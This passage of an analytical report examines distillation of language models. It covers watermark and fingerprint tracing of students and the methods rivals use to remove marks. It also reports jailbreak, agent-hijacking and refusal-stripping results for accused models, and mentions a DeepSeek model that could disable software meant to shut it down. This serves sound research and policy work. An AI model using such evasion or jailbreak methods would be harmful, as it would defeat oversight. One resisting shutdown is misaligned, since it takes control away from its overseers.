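Such mistakes could easily outnumber the correct detections. Suppose 100 of a developer's million accounts belong to copiers, and its detector catches all of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the rest. The developer would then give altered answers to about 1,000 honest customers, ten for every copier. Resellers make this worse, because unrelated customers who share an account with a copier would get the altered answers too. A copier that weights its training data as Allouah's student did might lose less from those answers than the customers would.

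## Can a copied model be traced to its teacher?

A model's owner can sometimes trace a student to its teacher, most reliably by watermarking the teacher's text before anyone copies it. A rival can weaken the watermark, but usually has to give up some of the benefit of distillation or keep the student's weights private. Methods that need no watermark are good at picking the right teacher from a short list, but worse at telling whether the list includes it. The public accusations of copying are based on account records rather than these tests.

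### How a watermark reaches the student

A text watermark is a slight statistical preference for certain words. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping et al., 2023) introduced a design that uses a secret key and the preceding word or words to select a random part of the vocabulary, called the green list, before each token. The owner's software then slightly raises the logits of the green tokens. Readers don't notice this, but anyone with the key can recompute every list and count the green tokens.

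If the green list covers a share γ of the vocabulary, about γT of any T tokens should be green by chance. If G of them are green, the z-score is

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{\gamma(1-\gamma)\,T}}$$

It measures how far the count is above expectation, in standard deviations. The p-value is the probability of a count at least that high if there is no watermark. Suppose the green list covers a quarter of the vocabulary:

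| Text | Tokens | Green tokens expected | Green tokens found | z-score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's | 100 | 25 | 50 | 5.8 | Under 1 in a million |
| Student's | 100 | 25 | 27 | 0.5 | About 1 in 3 |
| Student's | 10,000 | 2,500 | 2,700 | 4.6 | About 2 in a million |

A student trained on the teacher's text learns the preference for green words because the same green words keep appearing after the same preceding words. The preference is much weaker in the student, so the owner can't detect it in a short passage and has to score thousands of tokens.

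### How much marked data does the test need?

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive*, fine-tuned a first-generation Llama model on 100,000 instructions and answers from a Llama 2 chat model, varying the share that carried a watermark. The table gives the smallest share they tested that produced a p-value below 1 in 100,000.

| | Owner has the suspect's weights | Owner can only query the suspect |
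|---|---|---|
| Owner kept the answers it sold to the rival | 1% | 1% |
| Owner doesn't know which answers the rival used | 5% | About 10% |

The bottom row shows the more realistic case, since rivals use resellers and false accounts to conceal their identity. If the teacher's owner has the suspect model's weights, they can run watermarked text through the model and check which token it predicts at each position. Without the weights, they need around 10,000 queries.

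The test can also produce false positives, because the prompts contain watermarked text and a model that repeats words from its prompt will seem to carry the watermark. When Sander and colleagues counted these repeats, models that had never trained on watermarked text got an average p-value below 10⁻³⁰ in the query-only test. Excluding the repeats raised the average to 0.42, close to the 0.5 expected for such models.

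*TextSeal* (2026) reports that watermarks also pass to students through reasoning traces, which matter more to a rival than chat responses. All three watermarks it tested left a clear signal.

### Can a rival remove the mark?

In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried three ways to remove an inherited watermark. Two rewrote the training data, one with an ordinary paraphraser and the other with a paraphraser designed to avoid the words the watermark favours. The third counteracted the trained student's preference for those words as it generated text. The results below are for a 7-billion-parameter Llama student, 30,000 tokens of its text, and a watermark that depends on one preceding token. MT-Bench scores answer quality out of 10.

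| Student | p-value | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | not given | 2.64 |
| Trained on watermarked text | 10⁻⁷⁸ | 3.99 |
| Ordinary paraphrasing | 10⁻⁷ | 3.40 |
| Targeted paraphrasing | 0.74 | 2.94 |
| Counteracted during writing | 0.01 | 4.02 |

Ordinary paraphrasing left a clear trace and removed almost half of the student's gain from distillation. Targeted paraphrasing removed the trace but also most of the gain. Counteracting the watermark preserved the whole gain, and Pan and colleagues conclude that it eliminates the watermark thoroughly.

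The paper's own figures suggest that a small preference remains after counteracting the watermark. The p-value fell from 0.10 with 10,000 tokens to 0.01 with 30,000, as would be expected if some preference were left. If the trend continued, a million tokens, the number used in the paper for a different watermark, would give a z-score of about 13. The method also works only while the rival controls how the student generates text. If the rival releases the weights, as many Chinese developers do, anyone can test the student without the correction.

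Further training weakens the mark too. When a tenth of the data carried the watermark, a second round of fine-tuning on human text raised the p-value in Sander's experiment from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) reports that students lose a learned watermark after such training. The mark probably becomes too faint to detect in a short text but remains detectable over thousands of tokens.

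A rival that uses several teachers may also weaken their watermarks unintentionally. When Pan and colleagues took half the data from each of two teachers with different watermarks, the p-values rose from 10⁻²⁸ to 10⁻⁸ for one and from 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.003 for the other. This matters for the Chinese developers, whom the US agencies accuse of copying many American models at once.

The watermark's design may matter more than anything the rival does. A list that depends on more preceding tokens is harder to learn, because each combination appears less often in the training data. Pan and colleagues also tested SynthID-Text, the watermark Google uses in Gemini. It passed strongly to the student when it depended on one preceding token, but when it depended on two, they found no trace in a million tokens. According to Android Authority's *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text*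 (2026), Claude's watermark is based on SynthID-Text. If it depends on two or more preceding tokens, it may identify Claude's text well but be of little use for identifying Claude's students, at least without access to their weights.

### Fingerprints built for distillation

Ordinary watermarks were meant to identify text, and students pick them up by accident. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, designed one for students to learn. They adapted antidistillation sampling, again using a small proxy model in place of the unknown student. Instead of raising all green tokens equally, their method changes the logit of token t in proportion to

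$$\Delta_t = q_t\,(\mathbb{1}[t \in S] - L)$$

where q is the proxy's probability for the token, S is the green list, the bracketed indicator is 1 for green tokens and 0 for others, and L is the total probability of the green tokens. Suppose the proxy gives "so" 50%, "then" 45% and "thus" 5%, and the last two are green. L is then 0.5, and "then" gets nine times the boost of "thus". An ordinary watermark would boost both equally, and pushing an unlikely word costs quality while teaching the student little.

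On school mathematics problems, at equal teacher accuracy, the new fingerprint gave a p-value of 0.01 and the ordinary watermark 0.09. With no false positives, the fingerprint detected 55% of students and the watermark 24%. This is a real improvement, but a p-value of 0.01 is weak grounds for an accusation, since an owner who tested 100 unrelated models could expect to accuse about one of them. Stronger settings also make the teacher less accurate. In one experiment, the teacher solved 52% of problems with the fingerprint and almost 90% without it. Mathematics is a hard case because it leaves little choice of wording. In Sander's experiment, watermarking the chat data caused no clear loss of quality in the student.

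Some rivals take no text from the teacher. DeepSeek, for example, allegedly had Claude grade answers, and a grade has no wording to watermark. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) describes a way to mark the scores instead, so that a student trained on them shows detectable patterns in the form of its answers and its choice of solution strategy. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) tested a single pair of models, with the student trained only on 2,472 multiple-choice letters. The paper's fingerprint separated that student from unrelated models with an AUC of 0.88, up from 0.31 before distillation, while three older fingerprints failed.

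False positive rates for fingerprints are often estimated from very few models. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026), for instance, reports no false positives on three unmarked models. A test that wrongly flagged half of all unmarked models would still get this result one time in eight.

### Naming the teacher without a watermark

Even if the owner didn't mark the teacher's outputs, the student's writing style may reveal its teacher. Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught You That?*, trained GPT-2 students on the outputs of five candidate teachers. Comparing the wording of student and teacher barely beat guessing, and checking which teacher found the student's text most predictable was also unreliable. A classifier that used only common sequences of four parts of speech, such as adjective, noun, preposition, noun, worked better. It identified the right teacher 51% to 71% of the time,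 depending on the task, compared with 20% for guessing.

Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) got much better results in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* by comparing the suspect with an earlier version of itself. They measure how well both versions predict each candidate teacher's text, then look for the candidate whose text the later version has improved on most. For example, if the average error per token fell from 1.0 to 0.7 on teacher A's text and from 0.6 to 0.5 on teacher B's, the larger improvement would point to A. The suspect still predicts B's text better, but only because that text is easier to predict.

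The method picked the right teacher from four candidates for all 19 students the researchers trained. It also picked R1 from ten candidates for all seven public models known to have learned from it. In one test, 32 training examples were enough to identify the teacher. A teacher can also remain identifiable after its students are trained further. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) reports picking R1 for every tested descendant of its students, although other groups had trained those models further.

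An investigator seldom knows whether the true teacher is among the candidates. Rawat and colleagues therefore added a threshold that the leading candidate must clear, and repeated the test with the true teacher removed from the candidates.

| Students | True teacher listed: correctly named | True teacher removed: another wrongly named |
|---|---|---|
| 19 trained for the study, threshold set with the same teachers | 13 | 0 |
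| The same 19, threshold set with other teachers | 13 | 5 |
| 7 public students of R1 | 6 | 0 |

The second row is the closest to a real investigation of an unfamiliar teacher, and its false positive rate is 26%. Even zero errors in 19 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 15%. All of these models had a teacher, so the table doesn't show how often the method would wrongly identify a teacher for a model that had none.

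The method's worst limitation is its dependence on the teacher's reasoning traces. When the researchers used only R1's final answers instead of its full traces, it identified the right teacher for none of the seven models. The owners of most commercial teachers hide these traces, so the method is weakest for the companies that complain most about copying. It also needs the suspect model's probabilities and a suitable earlier version of that model.

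### Resemblance without copying

A tiny p-value rules out chance but not other explanations. Rawat and colleagues noticed that OpenAI's o1 uses unusual typographic characters, and that students of o1 become better at predicting them. All four o1 students they tested showed this effect, with gaps of 0.057 to 0.073 on their measure. But a Gemma model from Google, chosen as a control and presumed not to be a student of o1, also showed it, with a gap of 0.037 and a p-value of 5 × 10⁻¹¹.

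The researchers also applied their methods to models with unknown teachers, and call the results preliminary. Alibaba's QwQ-32B looked most like a student of R1. The timing fits, since R1 came out between QwQ's preview and its final version. R1 itself looked closest to o1 and the QwQ preview. Its gap on the o1 characters was 0.94, about 13 times that of any known o1 student. A gap that large may reflect the much older DeepSeek model used for comparison more than any link to o1. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which helped fund the study and has accused DeepSeek of copying o1.

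The strangest result was for GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open model, which looked most like a student of DeepSeek's R1 and the QwQ preview. Rawat and colleagues suspect that all three models share some influence from o1, and they had no good earlier version of GPT-OSS for comparison. An investigator who didn't know who made GPT-OSS might have wrongly accused its developer of copying DeepSeek.

Models can come to resemble each other even if no developer queried a rival's model. The web contains a lot of text written by chatbots, and DeepSeek's researchers say this explains any influence from OpenAI on V3. People paid to write training examples also sometimes use ChatGPT. Wadhwa and colleagues point out that teachers trained on the same data may share habits, which makes it harder to tell their students apart. *Who's Behind the Text?* (2026) attributed two known GPT students to GPT even though they had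 different base models. But it also found that four commercial models with no reported teacher resembled a single model family just as strongly. These four may be undisclosed students or may have learned from the same public text.

A model's answer when asked who made it is even weaker evidence. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found that 7 of 27 models misidentified themselves, and *Just Ask* (2026) found that 11 of 41 named the wrong developer, most often OpenAI. When asked in Chinese, Google's Gemini-Pro answered that it was a Baidu product, but hardly anyone would conclude from this that Google had copied Baidu.

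Li and colleagues attribute the mistakes to hallucination rather than copying, because the confused models' outputs differed clearly from those of the models they claimed to be. That rules out a relabelled copy but not distillation, because a student trained on some of a teacher's answers would also differ from it in most of what it writes.

### The evidence behind the accusations

Anthropic based its February 2026 accusations mainly on IP addresses, request metadata and infrastructure. For DeepSeek, it also cited shared payment methods and coordinated timing across accounts. It didn't describe any tests on finished models. Account records are better than model tests at showing who asked the questions, and they avoid the problem of public data, but they can't show that the answers were used to train a model.

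Anthropic may have had no good way to test whether a model was copied from Claude. Claude's full reasoning was hidden, so the method of Rawat and colleagues wouldn't work, and Claude's watermark seems to have been introduced after the copying. In *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, Anthropic commits to marking text from new models launched in the EU from August 2, 2026. A watermark test might be possible for models copied since then, but outsiders couldn't repeat it. Stellman (2026), in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, notes that AI companies keep their detectors and keys private, partly because a published key would make the watermark easier to remove or forge.

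As watermarked text spreads across the web, models trained on web text will also begin to pick up the mark without any deliberate copying. An owner could get around this by using a separate key for accounts it suspects of copying, since little text marked with that key would reach the public. An independent auditor could then test the suspect model with that key and with a thousand random ones. If only the real key gave a strong signal, the result would be much stronger evidence of copying than a list of IP addresses.

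## Do unauthorised copies lack their teachers' safeguards?

In independent tests, several models from the accused companies were easier to misuse than American models, but nobody has shown that copying was the cause. Their developers also chose how much safety training to give them. Many of these models have public weights, so anyone who downloads one can remove its refusals.

### What the accusers claim

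In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards" and are "unlikely to retain" the protections that American companies build. The post gives detailed counts of exchanges and accounts but reports no safety test of any copied model.

By October, Anthropic had changed its wording, writing that such models "have, in practice, been released without proportionally robust safeguards". The February version suggests that safeguards get lost in the copying. The October version is about what developers release, and the post's summary line refers to copying capabilities "without creating proportionally robust safeguards", which implies that each developer has to build safeguards. The October claim is easier to defend but harder to test, because a model that refuses most harmful requests could still have weaker safeguards than its abilities call for, and someone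 would have to decide what counts as proportional.

OpenAI made a similar claim in its February memo to US lawmakers. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge* reports the company's view that safeguards often disappear when a rival copies capabilities, and that this makes misuse easier in areas such as biology and chemistry. The Deep View reports a slightly weaker claim, that copying can produce models without key guardrails. OpenAI's post of November 2026 has a section called "Why distillation is a safety issue", but its student experiment, as O'Shei describes it, tested coding and defensive security skills rather than refusals.

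The Frontier Model Forum makes the strongest claim about what a student learns. It warns in a brief that a copy can be good at programming yet have picked up "little, if any" of its teacher's safety training, but it cites no experiment. CNAS mentions missing safety measures only in an endnote summarising the Forum's definition. CNAS itself argues that copied cyber skills would help Chinese hacking groups. A copy's refusals would hardly hinder those groups, since a state with its own copy of the weights could train them away.

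### Which safeguards can pass to a copy?

A student model can learn a safeguard from its teacher only if the safeguard affects the teacher's outputs, because the rival training the student has access only to those outputs.

Suppose a customer asks a commercial chatbot for help growing a dangerous pathogen. The model may refuse. If it starts to answer, a separate classifier may cut it off, and the provider may later close the account. A student trained on this customer's records could learn to refuse, because refusals are text, but it wouldn't acquire the classifier or the provider's ability to close accounts. A rival could record which prompts the provider blocks and train a classifier on them, but that would be a separate project.

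In practice, much of the protection against misuse comes from account checks and monitoring. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers attempts to use Claude for cyber operations, scams, surveillance and other harmful purposes between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic reports that it disrupted the activity in every case it describes. A developer can do this only while the model runs on servers where somebody can see the requests, and it can't see what people ask a model they have downloaded.

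In this sense, every copy lacks its teacher's safeguards. So does every other new model until its developer builds some, however it was trained.

Refusals are the only safeguard that copying could affect. The campaigns Anthropic describes mostly sought coding, reasoning and tool use, and such prompts seldom produce refusals. A rival who did collect refusals could delete them before training. The resulting dataset would therefore probably teach a student little about refusing. In the controlled experiments, even harmless data usually weakened a student's existing tendency to refuse.

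### Tests of the accused companies' models

The most direct comparison comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. In September 2025, it compared three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that R1-0528, an update of R1 and the most secure of the three, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the US models.

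CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads while doing a task for a user. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as agents built on leading US models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole login details.

A gap between 94% and 8% is too large to attribute to the choice of prompts or judge, even though the US government has an interest in these results and the Commerce Secretary presented them as proof that "American AI dominates". The results also contrast with DeepSeek's own tests, in which the original R1 had scored about the same as GPT-4o on safety.

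CAISI's later *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) had more mixed results. It examined a model from Z.AI, the company that Anthropic accuses of copying American models' cyber skills. GLM-5.2 was about as capable at cyber tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier.

| Test | Result for GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|
| 30 openly malicious cyber requests | Refused most, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks |
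| 10 tasks in developing software exploits | Never refused |
| Sensitive biology questions | Answered more than US models did, but fewer than other Chinese models |
| Hijacking with 31 public attacks | Never hijacked |
| Hijacking with attacks developed for each model | Held out longer than other open models, but not as long as closed US models |

The first two rows show how much the framing matters. The 30 requests stated a malicious purpose, while the exploit tasks were technical work with no stated victim. A model can learn to refuse the first kind and still help with the second.

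The test conditions also differed. CAISI reached the US models through cloud services, with the filters ordinary customers face. It downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's model and ran them on its own servers, without any filters that Z.AI or DeepSeek might add to their own services. It warns that tests through those services could give different results. The comparison fairly shows what a malicious user can get from each model, but it doesn't separate the refusals a model has learned from the effect of the filters around it. CAISI also had versions of the US models without the outer filters, which it used to measure capability. Sending those versions the same harmful requests would show how much of the gap comes from the models themselves.

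The evidence on Moonshot's Kimi models is less complete. CAISI's published evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, from late 2025, covers capability, political censorship and adoption, but not jailbreaks or hijacking. In July 2026, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested the cyber skills of its successor, Kimi K3. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploit development or offensive operations. The testers had switched off the outer filters of the closed US models, so the assessment does not show whether those models would have been less likely to help.

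FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, attacked two more recent models. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests made directly and up to 99.4% under a simple attack. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports success rates of 98% to 100% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro in every area tested, including chemical and biological weapons. A public jailbreak written for the previous model worked unchanged.

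Kimi K3.1 Pro does have safeguards, but they fail when somebody tries to get round them. The model would have seemed very safe in a test that used only direct requests. These rates can't be compared with the 8% for US models in CAISI's test, because the attacks were different.

### Why these tests don't isolate distillation

Safeguards vary from one release to the next. According to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), a Chinese safety group found stronger safety controls in DeepSeek's latest model than in earlier ones, although the model could still disable software meant to shut it down. DeepSeek has also paid Concordia AI to evaluate its V4 Pro 0813 model. Concordia's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) states that Concordia designed and ran the tests itself, that DeepSeek could not revise the findings, and that the fee did not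 depend on them. If a developer can strengthen its safeguards between releases, weak safeguards are at least partly a result of its priorities.

CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking also tested for political censorship. The model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese, and 7% in English. Some of this agreement may come from the Chinese text it trained on. But if Moonshot trained the model to handle sensitive topics in a particular way, it could presumably have trained the model to resist jailbreaks as well.

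Models can also lose their safeguards because their weights are public. CAISI notes that people can strip refusals from any open-weight model. One method is abliteration, which removes the model's refusal direction, as Budathoki and colleagues did in their small experiment. CAISI tested no model altered in this way, so its figures measure only how easily people can misuse these models through prompts. People can also strip refusals from OpenAI's gpt-oss, which has public weights but which nobody calls an unauthorised copy.

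The third difficulty is that outsiders don't know how much each model learned from American models, so they can't check whether models with more copied data have weaker safeguards. The US agencies and Lambert disagree even about whether Kimi K3 used data from Claude Fable 5.

Companies other than the accused ones also distil models. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert calls distillation an industry-standard technique. He writes that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models come largely from Chinese open-weight models, that his own institute's Olmo models learned from a mix of open and closed models, and that xAI has distilled from OpenAI. A fair test of the claim would include these models and separate those distilled with permission from those distilled without it, though permission should make no difference to what a student learns.

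Press reports have made the same kind of causal guess about capability. In the headline of *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, The Decoder adds that distillation "may explain why". The assessment it reports does not mention distillation, and less computing power or different training tasks would explain the gap just as well.

### An experiment that would settle it

Outsiders can't repeat a Chinese developer's training with and without the distilled data because, as CNAS points out, they lack the developer's starting model, its own training data and the distilled data.

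For safeguards, a smaller experiment would do. It needs four students that start from the same checkpoint:

| Training answers | Without safety training | With safety training |
|---|---|---|
| From the American teacher | Student A | Student B |
| From another source, to the same prompts | Student C | Student D |

The prompts should resemble those in the reported campaigns, mostly coding and tool use. The researchers would give B and D the same safety training, then test all four on direct harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests that an overcautious model might refuse. They would also have to measure ability, since a student that complies but can't write a working exploit is less dangerous than one that can.

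If A and C each complied with about 60% of harmful requests, and safety training reduced both rates to 5%, copying would have made no difference, and a developer that released A would only have skipped the safety training. If B instead still complied with 25% while D complied with 5%, copying would have made the model harder to make safe, and Anthropic's February claim would be largely right. The controlled experiments on refusals make the first result more likely, because students usually lost about as many refusals without a teacher as with one. But those students were small, and their teachers were far weaker than Claude.

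Anthropic and OpenAI are well placed to run this experiment. Both have already trained students on their own models' reasoning to measure how much ability transfers. Testing those students on a standard set of harmful requests would take very little extra work, but neither company seems to have published such a result.

### Does the cause matter?

On the present evidence, weak safeguards seem to result more from developers' decisions about release than from distillation itself. American developers distil their own large models into small ones and then add safeguards. A Chinese developer could do the same with a model that learned from Claude, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's low rate of compliance with direct requests suggests that Moonshot added some safeguards.

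The usual reply is that the outcome matters more than its cause. An attack carried out with the help of Kimi K3 does the same harm whether the model's safeguards were lost during training or never added. A commentary in Just Security argues along these lines that copiers obtain frontier capabilities without doing the safety work that went into the original.

This concern has some merit, because the models can already do some harm. In a test by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. The testers concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended companies by itself if someone directed it and gave it access to the network. The simulation had no active defenders. The best US models got considerably further, but they normally run behind filters and monitoring.

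The cause still matters for choosing a remedy. Blocking distillation reduces the danger only insofar as it leaves rivals with less capable models, and nobody has measured that effect. It would not improve the safeguards on the models they release instead. Better safety training would help where people use the model through the developer's own service, but not much once the weights are public. Anthropic treats public release as a separate problem, writing that the risk "multiplies" if a distilled model becomes open-source.
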